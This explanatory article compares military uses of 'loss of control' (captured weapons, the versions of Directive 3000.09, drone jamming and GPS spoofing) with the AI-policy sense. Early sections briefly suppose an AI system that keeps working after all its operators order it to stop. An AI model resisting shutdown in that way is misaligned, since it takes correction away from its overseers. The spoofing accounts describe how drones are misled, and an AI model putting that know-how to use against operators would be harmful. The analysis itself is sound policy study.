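# Loss of control in military doctrine: captured weapons, nuclear command and the meaning of the term for advanced AI

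## What do armed forces mean by control, and by losing it?

In defence documents, "loss of control" often means that a weapon, or command over it, has passed from its rightful holder to an enemy, a thief or a rebel unit. In research and policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

People use "loss of control" to describe quite different events. An enemy might break into a military drone's radio link and fly it to an enemy airfield. The drone would still work perfectly and respond to every command it received, but the commands would come from the enemy. The term is also used when an AI system carries on with a task after its operators, its developer and everyone else with access have told it to stop, which could happen even if nobody had stolen the system and nobody else was steering it.

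Lawmakers have begun to write the AI sense of the term into rules. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk. Defence ministries are beginning to adopt the same models, so an officer and an AI developer who both promise to prevent loss of control may have different failures and remedies in mind. Encryption, locks and guards keep out a captor, but they do little to stop a system from ignoring its rightful owner.

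### Four meanings of control

Much of the confusion arises because defence writers use "control" to mean at least four things: the authority to command, custody of a weapon, the ability to direct a system, and the handling of a vehicle.

The US military's standard glossary, the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), first defines control as "authority that may be less than full command", which a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate or other organizations. The entry then lists some specialist senses: survey marks on a map, pressure on a person or group to make them respond as directed, and a marking that governs who may receive an intelligence document. These definitions are from the November 2021 edition. The current edition dates from December 2025, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*. Its full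 text is on a site that requires a military access card, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *DoD Terminology Program* page explains, but older editions are public.

The Department of Defense defines command and control, or C2, as the authority and direction that "a properly designated commander" exercises over the forces under that commander to carry out a mission. The definition describes a lawful relation between people, so a mutineer who gives orders to a battalion does not have command and control of it in this sense, even if the soldiers obey.

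A separate entry defines the command and control system as the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and personnel that a commander needs to plan and direct operations. This distinction affects what counts as a loss, because a commander whose radios are jammed keeps the authority to command but loses the means of exercising it. Practitioners do not always distinguish the two. *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, an article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, attributes some of the friction in the field to people who mischaracterize command and control and conflate it with related functions.

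Custody concerns who holds the weapon and answers for it. The 2021 Dictionary defines it as the responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and components, for access to them, and for keeping account of them. "Control" here means something much closer to safekeeping than to command. The guards at a nuclear storage site have custody of the warheads but no authority to order their use. An older Dictionary entry, reproduced in *You Could Look It Up* (Aftergood, 2016) when it was new, uses "control" in this custody sense to describe loss. Its definition of "improvised nuclear device" included a nuclear weapon "no longer in the control of a competent authority or custodian". The definition applies whether or not the new possessor could set the weapon off.

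The plainest of the four meanings is the ability to direct a system: an operator sends a command and the machine carries it out. The drone's owner loses this kind of control to the enemy, and it is the kind closest to the worry about AI. The Dictionary's entry for "control" does not include it. This is understandable, because the Department of Defense admits a term only if an ordinary English dictionary is inadequate for its purposes, and the ordinary word is adequate for operating a machine. The closest sense in the entry concerns pressure on "an agent or group", which also depends on whether the controlled party responds, but it comes from the vocabulary of human operations and does not concern equipment.

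Control in the sense of handling is narrower still. A pilot whose aircraft stalls has lost control of it, even if the pilot is in the cockpit, has valid orders and is moving the stick correctly. Stix and colleagues found that loss of control in civil aviation commonly means that an aircraft has departed from its intended flightpath, and US road-safety regulators use the phrase similarly for a car that yaws off the driver's intended path. In these cases the machine receives the command, but physical conditions prevent it from responding as intended.

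The four can vary independently, as a single drone illustrates. A squadron commander has authority over its missions, a ground crew has custody of it in the hangar, a remote pilot directs it, and the pilot and autopilot together handle it in the air. Someone who steals it from the hangar gains custody, but may gain nothing more if the control software is locked. Someone who takes over the radio link can direct it, but gets custody only when it lands. Ice on the wings can make it impossible to handle without helping any enemy. In all these cases the commander still has authority over the drone, though that authority may have little practical effect.

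Control of the drone passes to another party when a thief takes custody of it or an enemy takes over the link, but nobody has control when its wings ice up. Nobody has control either when the radio connection breaks, which operators call a lost link, at least until the connection returns. The same is true of the AI system that ignores everyone, though that case is complicated because the system itself is still acting.

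### What the defence documents mean by losing it

The most useful guide to the military uses of "loss of control" comes from a search for a definition that officials could apply to AI. Stix, Hallensleben and their co-authors work at Apollo Research, which studies whether advanced AI models deceive their evaluators and pursue goals their developers did not intend. They found no agreed definition in the AI literature, so they looked at industries with a longer record of managing dangerous technology, including defence, to see whether a definition would transfer.

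Stix and colleagues found "loss of control", or a similar phrase, used in four ways in US defence documents. It can refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to mishaps and near-mishaps in air combat, to interference with command and control, or to information being lost, stolen or compromised. Five documents support the weapons use: the Pentagon's 2006 review of defence strategy, its 2014 strategy for countering weapons of mass destruction, a 2016 manual on nuclear weapon security, the 2017 text of its directive on autonomous weapons, and a 2020 directive on nuclear weapon incidents. Four more documents, including the Dictionary, support the other three uses.

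This one-sentence survey cites the documents without quoting them. It shows that the uses exist but not how common each one is, and because all nine documents are American, it is no evidence about other armed forces. It also gives one description of both autonomous and nuclear weapons, although the documents on the two differ in wording and in the concerns they address. The three minor uses deserve a closer look because some of the phrases fit their documents much better than others.

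The Department of Defense (2007) uses the term precisely in its privacy regulation, DoD 5400.11-R. The regulation defines lost, stolen or compromised information, which it also calls a breach, as "actual or possible loss of control", unauthorized disclosure or unauthorized access involving personal information. The definition applies when unauthorized people gain access or potential access to the information for an unauthorized purpose, and one or more individuals will be harmed. A clerk who leaves a laptop full of personnel files on a train may therefore have caused a loss of control even if nobody opens it, since a possible loss and potential access are enough.

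Information also differs from a warhead in that a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Under the definition, the department can therefore lose control of records while still holding all of them. This meaning of control is close to custody, but it depends on who has access to the information rather than who physically possesses it. In May 2021 the department cancelled the regulation's section on handling such incidents and replaced it with a manual on breach response, a volume of the Department of Defense's *DoD Privacy and Civil Liberties Programs* (2021). Civilian agencies use the term in the same way, which Stix and colleagues trace to guidance from the White House budget office and the federal cybersecurity agency.

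The evidence for naval aviation is thinner. Stix and colleagues cite OPNAVINST 3750.6R, the US Navy's 2001 instruction on its aviation safety programme, which was amended for the fourth time in 2009. They read it as applying "loss of control" to mishaps and near-mishaps during air combat, but do not quote its wording. On that reading, the phrase has its ordinary aviation meaning, which concerns the handling of the aircraft, and the use is military only because the pilot is flying in combat. An enemy may be the reason the pilot is manoeuvring so hard, but the enemy does not gain possession of the aircraft.

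Interference with command and control rests on two documents, and the match is loosest here. One is Special Publication 800-59 (2003) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that sets technical standards for the US government. Stix and colleagues again interpret the document without quoting it, so it is weak support for any exact meaning. The other is the 2021 Dictionary. Its entry for "control" does not define losing control, but the phrase "total loss of command and control" appears under "cross-loading", the practice of spreading leaders, key weapons and key equipment across several aircraft, ships or vehicles. The Department of Defense says this is meant to help units assemble quickly on landing and to ensure that losing one aircraft or vehicle does not mean losing the whole command.

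If that is the passage Stix and colleagues had in mind, "interference" describes it only loosely, since the aircraft might have gone down to enemy fire or to engine failure. Either way, the people able to give orders are gone, and nobody acquires their authority. Control is lost even though every weapon may still be in friendly hands, because the soldiers who landed safely have working weapons but no one to direct them as a unit.

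The phrase "loss of control" is just as ambiguous outside defence. In the nuclear industry, Stix and colleagues report, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the disappearance of licensed radioactive material. US nuclear regulators used it in the second sense in the title of a 2004 report on a caesium source that went missing from a well-drilling operation and exposed members of the public to radiation. The difference between a process that nobody can stop and a missing object is roughly the difference between a disobedient AI system and a captured drone.

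Stix and colleagues concluded that such varied definitions are of limited use for AI, and that other sectors have yet to account for a technology that might itself drive the loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, says more mildly that such definitions "often map poorly" onto the role AI systems might play. The point about the technology seems stronger than the one about variety. Variety alone is not much of an obstacle, since most of these uses become clear once the reader knows which kind of control has been lost, and to whom. But in all three minor uses, control is lost through theft, clerical carelessness, enemy fire or aerodynamics, and never because the thing out of control is pursuing an end of its own.

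This variety is deliberate. The Department of Defense expressly lets its components publish definitions for their own specialist fields, so privacy officers and naval safety officers can each mean something different by losing control without breaking the rules. The Dictionary holds some 2,500 terms for general use, while a separate repository lists more than 25,000 from individual policy documents.

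### Which of these documents bind

The weight a phrase deserves depends partly on the kind of document it appears in. A directive sets policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out, while a manual gives the procedures for doing so. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, list an instruction that sets policy on developing doctrine and a manual that lays out the process. Directives and manuals are both binding on the parts of the department to which they apply. Regulations are binding too. The foreword to the 2007 privacy regulation made its use mandatory for every component of the department and forbade supplementary instructions that conflicted with it.

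A strategy sets out goals, threats and priorities. It guides plans and budgets but seldom contains a rule that an officer could be found to have broken. Doctrine is guidance on how to employ forces, and the Department of Defense distinguishes it from both policy and strategy. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the official description since January 2019 has been that joint doctrine, which is common to all the US services, "constitutes official advice" and that the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations.

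Many of the Dictionary's definitions come from doctrine, which is advisory, but the department also makes the Dictionary the primary source of terms for policy, strategy and planning documents. Doctrinal terms may not conflict with law, regulation or policy.

Whether a document is binding matters considerably for how it defines loss of control. Under the 2007 privacy regulation, a finding that an office had possibly lost control of personal records triggered notification rules, so a broader definition meant that people had to act more often. A strategy that warns of lost weapons is meant to get planners to prepare for a danger, and it can be vague about where the danger begins. The directive on autonomous weapons is binding, so its drafters had less room for vagueness.

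## What did the US directive on autonomous weapons mean by loss of control, and what replaced it?

Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was written to guard against unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its operators did not mean to attack, and "loss of control of the system". The second version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept unintended engagements but dropped the phrase "loss of control of the system".

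Both versions of the directive cover autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. They also cover semi-autonomous weapons, such as many homing missiles, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Neither version covers cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles. The directive therefore doesn't apply to the capture of an unarmed surveillance drone, even though that might be a serious loss.

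### Eleven uses and two readings

The phrase "loss of control" appears eleven times in the 2012 directive. Three uses continue "to unauthorized parties", and the other eight stop at "the system". The Department of Defense made what it called administrative changes to the directive in May 2017 and kept all eleven uses. Stix and colleagues took their example of an adversary gaining control of an autonomous weapon from this amended text, which the department had replaced by the time they wrote.

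The three longer phrases describe someone without authority gaining control of the weapon. The eight shorter ones could be shorthand for the same thing, or they could also cover any case in which the operators can no longer direct the weapon, even if nobody else can either. The glossary defines neither "loss of control" nor "unauthorized parties".

The choice between the readings matters in fairly few cases. Suppose an armed drone stops responding to its crew. If an enemy has taken over the radio link, the crew has lost control under either reading. If the drone bombs the wrong convoy, that is an unintended engagement under either reading. But if a software fault makes the drone ignore every command and fly on without firing until its fuel runs out, this is one of the two harms only under the broader reading.

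The broader reading rests mainly on the glossary's definition of "failures". A failure is any loss of intended functionality or any inability to perform as designed. The possible causes listed include both accidents and attacks: human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals that it accepts as real). Six of the eight short uses concern failures "that could lead to" loss of control. Since a malfunction is a failure, it can presumably lead to loss of control even if no enemy has taken the weapon.

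This inference is weaker than it looks, because the definition lists causes, while the disagreement is about the result. A coding error can let a hacker in, and an engine fault can bring a drone down in enemy territory, where it could be captured. Jamming is hostile, but it doesn't give the jammer command of the weapon. Two of the three longer phrases also follow the words "failures that could lead to", so the drafters evidently saw no conflict between listing many kinds of causes and limiting the result to takeover.

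The cross-references also suggest that the short form means the same as the long one. The enclosure on testing uses the short form, but it says that the tests are "in accordance with" the policy paragraph that has the long one. The drafters used the long form again for the official who evaluates those tests. Two more of the short uses, in the instructions for senior reviewers, copy a policy formula about "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or loss of control" but omit the three words that follow "control" in the original. Drafters who wanted to add a wider danger are unlikely to have done so by leaving words out.

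The phrase is therefore probably shorthand. But an official who read only the senior-review instructions could have taken it to include a runaway weapon. Testers also had to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which can occur without an enemy.

### What the 2023 drafters wrote instead

The reissue is longer (24 pages to the original's 15, according to Breaking Defense), but all eleven clauses have recognizable successors. The drafters wrote of interference by unauthorized parties in four of these successors and only of failures in the other seven.

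| Subject of the clause | Loss of control in 2012 | Replacement in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on robustness | to unauthorized parties | failures |
| Policy on hardware and software design | to unauthorized parties | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Aim of testing | unqualified | failures |
| Review before development: design | unqualified | failures |
| Review before development: test plans | unqualified | interference by unauthorized parties |
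| Review before fielding: safeguards | unqualified | failures |
| Review before fielding: test results | unqualified | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Oversight of safety and test standards | unqualified | interference by unauthorized parties |
| Oversight of developmental testing | unqualified | failures |
| Evaluation by the operational test director | to unauthorized parties | failures |
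| Design duty of the armed services | unqualified | failures |

The replacements do not follow the old distinction between clauses that included "to unauthorized parties" and clauses that did not. Two of the three that included the phrase now mention only failures. Three that left it out now mention unauthorized parties, which suggests that the 2023 drafters also took the short form to mean takeover, although they may have been narrowing its meaning on purpose.

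Interference is broader than takeover, because an enemy who jams a drone's link or corrupts its data interferes with the drone without directing it. The drafters also added four clauses on monitoring weapons for their resistance to interference, so the number of references to unauthorized parties rose from three to eight.

The word "failures" has also changed in effect. The drafters kept the list of causes almost unchanged but added a sentence explaining what it means to minimize the probability and consequences of failure. A programme has to reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements enough to bring the risk "to acceptable levels" while the weapon can still carry out its mission. It does not have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

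The part about never engaging targets rules out the absurdly literal reading that the safest weapon is one that never fires. The part about acceptable levels matters more, because in the clauses that now mention only failures, unintended engagements alone determine whether a programme has done enough. A drone that ignores all commands and flies off without firing has still failed, but an office that had done nothing to make this less likely could argue that it had met its duty. The same argument would apply to a drone that an enemy brings down intact, but the interference clauses cover that case.

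Other changes tighten the limits on a weapon that is working. The 2012 directive already required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2023 version added limits on geographic area and on other environmental and operational conditions. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must terminate the engagement or "obtain" further input from an operator before continuing, where the 2012 version said "seek". The difference matters when a weapon's radio fails, because it can still seek input without being able to obtain it. But the 2012 directive called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved in these ways, and the 2023 version called only for "sufficient confidence".

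Both versions call for clear procedures by which trained operators can activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The reissue adds the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020. Under the "Governable" principle, engineers must build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to the AI sense of loss of control, because it concerns how the system behaves rather than who has taken it. The principle applies only to AI capabilities, and it leaves open how anyone would switch off a weapon whose communications link had failed.

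The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive does not repeat this requirement and includes degraded communications only in its list of causes of failure.

The definitions preserve some of the rule's effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its designers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A drone programmed to choose its own targets when its link drops has an intended autonomous mode, so senior officials would have to approve it. This was roughly true before as well, because a weapon that broke the 2012 rule was not exempt. But the old rule specified what must not happen when the link failed, while the new test covers only the modes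 designers intend. A fault that makes a weapon start choosing targets is not an intended mode, so it falls under the general duty to minimize failures instead.

### From the risk of takeover to design, testing and review

Under the current policy, designers must match their safeguards to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorized parties. A large armed aircraft would presumably need more protection than a small, short-range drone. The safeguards include cybersecurity, which protects the owner's ability to direct the weapon, and anti-tamper mechanisms, which limit the damage if someone else gets hold of it by preventing or slowing attempts to study, alter or use it. Designers must also choose technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and weapons that use AI must be resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing.

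The 2012 directive called for realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", and the 2023 version specifies that these adversaries take realistic and practicable countermeasures. Testers must also run repeated cyber tests to verify that a weapon can survive in contested cyberspace. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that its algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data.

This work continues after the weapon enters service. The organization that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. A new enemy jamming technique could be such a change. The testing is meant to keep the department confident that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and "resist interference by unauthorized parties".

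Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design, including its anti-tamper features and cybersecurity, minimizes failures, and that the test plans are rigorous enough for the harm that interference could cause. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the safeguards exist, that the tests covered possible enemy action and that someone is monitoring for new causes of failure. They must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

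An approved weapon has to go through the review again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. A new form of enemy interference can therefore require another review.

The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. In 2023 the drafters extended the last exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles, which are the most exposed to having their control link hijacked. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the design and testing requirements still apply.

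### Did the deletion weaken the policy?

Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found that the new directive had shortcomings similar to the old one's. For example, it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The two organizations urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and called for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons.

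Deleting "loss of control" arguably weakened the policy on runaway weapons, but the case is much less strong for captured ones. A reader of the 2012 text could at least argue that a weapon no one controlled was a harm in itself, even if it hit nothing. The added sentence on minimizing failure makes that argument very hard to sustain. The provisions against outsiders, however, have grown, and they apply before an enemy has gained full control. Anyone who thinks the 2012 drafters meant only takeover will conclude that the deletion itself did little to weaken the policy.

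Both versions of the directive require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is the subject of a separate dispute, because many governments and campaigners in international talks prefer the term "human control". The American argument for "judgment" is based on when the person decides. A commander who chooses the weapon, the area and the moment of launch has exercised judgment, even if nobody can recall the weapon afterwards. A strict requirement for control after launch would rule out many "fire and forget" missiles, which both versions accept. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy has never required a "human in the loop".

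The weakness of this case is that a commander can judge carefully before launch and still have no means of stopping a weapon that goes wrong afterward. The standard of judgment also did not replace "loss of control", because the 2012 text already contained both. The drafters kept the word "control" elsewhere in the 2023 text. A semi-autonomous weapon must still leave the decision to select targets under "operator control", and a new definition describes a remotely operated platform as one that an operator actively controls.

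The official reasons for the reissue do not explain the deletion. The Department of Defense cited changes in the department and in the world over the previous decade, and its requirement to reissue directives within a set time. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news story, also cited advances in technology and reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. Outside analysts mostly agreed. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found that the update clarified the policy without substantially changing it, and the Arms Control Association thought the new version "remarkably similar" to the old one on a first reading. The drafters may have thought the phrase redundant, ambiguous, or awkward in a debate about human control, but these are guesses.

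### The directive in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one. The department may have completed a revision without releasing it.

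The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version would have to reflect. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A hijacked weapon would fail this test, as would one that responded to no one's commands, so the definition covers both readings of the 2012 phrase. A separate term, "steerability", refers to the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. That idea comes from AI development and has no counterpart in either version of the directive.

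The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no adversary or commercial entity can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that could switch off such a system remotely would thus pose the same kind of problem as an enemy hacker. The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

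A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried update could weaken testing. He raised the possibility that a foreign adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into striking friendly troops or local civilians, hoping that the host country would then restrict US access to its bases. In this scenario, which combines the two harms in the 2012 directive, the adversary might only need to mislead the weapon's sensors rather than take it over.

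Some analysts want the next version of the directive to cover more kinds of system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for takeover because the 2023 text excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. If an enemy corrupted targeting software in a headquarters but not the missiles, officials could disagree about whether the directive's protections had ever applied.

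Congress may settle some of this by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law. Weapons would need methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The department would also have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would include incidents like the drone that flew off without firing.

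The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has not visibly changed the policy. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It still needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027. According to a memo of 30 November, the command's mission is approved and a commander must be nominated by 7 January 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Neither article mentions Directive 3000.09.

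The 2023 directive would apply to the new Autonomous Warfare Command as it does to every combatant command, so its leaders would have to use weapons in the way reviewers approved. It is less clear who would be responsible for the design of those weapons. The directive assigns the duties to build and test weapons against interference to the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, a combatant command that the drafters listed by name. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for the new command, and its planners are due to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December. If the command starts to buy its own weapons, the drafters of the next version will need to add it to the list of bodies with those duties.

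## How have uncrewed and automated weapons slipped from their operators' control?

Directive 3000.09 requires US weapons to resist interference by unauthorized parties. A few kinds of interference let an enemy use the weapon, but most only deprive its owner of control. Some of the deadliest failures have involved no enemy interference.

### What an adversary can do

The simplest kind of interference is jamming, which drowns the radio link in noise. The operator can no longer send commands or receive the weapon's sensor data, but the jammer does not gain control of the weapon. In April 2011 the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board warned, in a report quoted by UAS Vision, that jamming of commercial satellite links was already "a widely available technology".

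An adversary can also mislead a weapon's sensors with decoys or spoofing, without interfering with its control link. A misled drone still follows its owner's commands, but it does so using false information, such as a wrong position. Often this only keeps the owner from getting the intended result, as when an inflatable tank draws a missile away from a real one. But an adversary who can keep adjusting the false information may be able to steer the weapon and so gain a degree of control over it.

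In a takeover, the adversary sends commands that the weapon accepts as genuine. This transfers the ability to direct the weapon, but not custody of it.

Whoever captures a weapon has custody of it but may not be able to operate it. Even a weapon that never works again can be valuable, because engineers can study its design and perhaps read its stored data.

Corrupting the supply chain means tampering with parts or software before the owner receives them. It is a way to cause the other results, since a hidden flaw could disable a weapon or let someone take it over years later. In February 2025, Russian state media reported that someone had planted explosives in video goggles donated to Russian drone pilots. The goggles could injure a pilot and keep a drone on the ground, but they gave nobody else control of it.

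The owner may not know which of these has happened. Jamming, for example, can look much like a broken antenna to an operator whose screen has gone blank.

### Steering a drone with false signals

Engineers at the University of Texas at Austin produced the clearest public evidence that an outsider can move a drone without breaking into its radio link. On 19 June 2012, with the agreement of the Department of Homeland Security, they tried to capture a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico using false satellite navigation signals. The drone was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 model that police forces used. Like almost all civilian drones, it relied on civilian Global Positioning System (GPS) signals, which are unencrypted, so a receiver has no built-in way to tell a counterfeit signal from a real one.

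*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a trial in which a team used counterfeit satellite navigation signals to make a drone descend against its operator's orders. The operator had ordered it to hover about 60 feet up. From a hilltop some 620 metres away, the team transmitted signals that overpowered the genuine ones and indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot descended to correct for the supposed climb. Todd Humphreys, who directed the laboratory, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee the month after the trial that a safety pilot took manual control at about 10 feet to prevent a crash. The receiver had a standard check that discards satellite signals that disagree with the rest, but it didn't catch the counterfeits because they all agreed with one another.

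The attackers changed the autopilot's estimate of the drone's position and motion without sending it any commands. The autopilot was still following its owner's last order, to hover, and it responded to the false estimate by flying the drone towards the ground. Manual control still worked, so the safety pilot could reverse the loss of control and rescue the drone.

Across the trials at White Sands and on campus, the researchers achieved short-term control of a drone in three dimensions. Shepard and colleagues thought that making a drone crash was not difficult for anyone with such equipment, but that "fine-grained control certainly is". It requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and to predict how its autopilot will react. The trials were strong evidence that an attacker can deny a drone to its owner by crashing it, but they showed only brief,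 partial success at taking one over, which would mean being able to land it on a chosen runway, for example.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) later worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They counted a drone as captured once the attacker could eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity, and treated controlling it after that as a separate problem. In the field, they demonstrated only rudimentary control. A 2022 paper, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, also addressed the difficulty of fully controlling a drone by GPS spoofing alone without crashing it. Its experiments used popular commercial models from DJI and Autel in a controlled chamber, a much easier setting than open sky.

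Some specialists thought the 2012 result had caused too much alarm. James Farrell, a navigation engineer, examined the drone's settings in a letter published in GPS World, *Using One Part of GPS, Ignoring Another*. The manufacturer's chief scientist had told him that the drone took its height from a pressure sensor rather than GPS, but still used GPS for its vertical speed. An operator could have turned that input off from the control station, and the drone "would still fly fine". Farrell concluded that "the sky is not falling" and that conditions had not been entirely normal.

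The researchers had already addressed this point by reporting that the drone was configured as the manufacturer sold it. Farrell's setting would have prevented the dive, but probably not a sideways push, because the drone still relied on GPS for its horizontal position. The objection is more useful as advice to owners than as a rebuttal. A more important limit is that the test used civilian signals. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), it proved that someone could take over "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". Military GPS signals are encrypted, and Shepard and colleagues considered them extremely difficult to spoof.

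### The American drone that came down in Iran

One motive for the Texas trials was Iran's claim to have done the same thing to a US military-grade aircraft. On 29 November 2011, operators lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was flying from Afghanistan. Five days later Iran announced that it had the drone. ISAF Joint Command, part of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, replied in *ISAF releases statement on missing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2011) that the "operators of the UAV lost control of the aircraft". That wording fits a malfunction, a lost link and a hijacking equally well.

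Iran's account of how it obtained the drone changed. Some of the first reports from the country suggested that its forces had shot the drone down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran says its military has U.S. drone in its possession* (2011). That was hard to reconcile with the largely intact aircraft that soon appeared on Iranian state television.

An unnamed Iranian engineer who said he was working on the captured drone gave a fuller account in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications link, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false GPS coordinates so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. He also said that the two sites were at nearly the same altitude, and that an error of a few metres had caused the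 damage to the drone's underside, which banners had hidden on television.

This account rests on one anonymous source who had reason to exaggerate, and Iran released nothing that would let outsiders check it. It is detailed and consistent, though, and the former US Navy electronic warfare specialist Robert Densmore told the Christian Science Monitor that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible". Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals. They also mentioned a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS when the military signals failed, in which case an adversary might have jammed the military signals and counterfeited the civilian ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 worked this way.

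US officials blamed a malfunction, partly because the drone was supposed to fly back to base by itself if it lost its data link (Dawn, 2011). This is a good argument against jamming alone, but a weaker one against the engineer's version, in which the drone was flying back to base but its navigation system had the wrong location for the base.

The CIA reviewed the loss for ten weeks, but its findings are public only through anonymous officials who spoke to Fox News. Investigators reportedly thought that one of the drone's three main data streams had begun to send bad information to its operator, who might then have landed it by mistake. A congressional official said the cause was "a U.S. technical problem" and not Iranian interference or jamming. However, the investigators did not have the aircraft and could not reproduce the fault. Another US official told the Washington Free Beacon that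 US reports on the incident indicated spoofing.

The evidence shows that the operators lost control of the drone and that Iran obtained it mostly intact, but not that anyone in Iran ever directed it in flight. The malfunction theory has somewhat better support because it comes from people who had access to the flight data, though they also had an interest in denying that Iran could hijack American drones.

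Whatever brought down the American RQ-170 that Iran captured, Iran had learned enough from it by 2018 to build aircraft of its own. In February of that year, an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed into Israeli airspace, and the Israeli Air Force's chief of staff called it a copy of the RQ-170, according to C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*. An Israeli specialist counted two Iranian designs based on the American aircraft, one of which Iran had displayed with four guided munitions.

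### Jamming, spoofing and reuse in Ukraine

Interfering with drones has become routine in the war in Ukraine. An officer in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade, call sign "Secret", described his unit's methods in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026). When the unit jams a Russian drone, the drone does what its makers programmed it to do without a signal. Some drones carry on, while others turn back towards the last place where reception was good. The unit exploits the second response by switching the jamming on and off, so that the drone flies back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

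This is denial with an element of steering. The Ukrainians send the drone no commands and could not order it to attack anything, but they decide roughly where it stays. They can do this only because its fallback behaviour is predictable.

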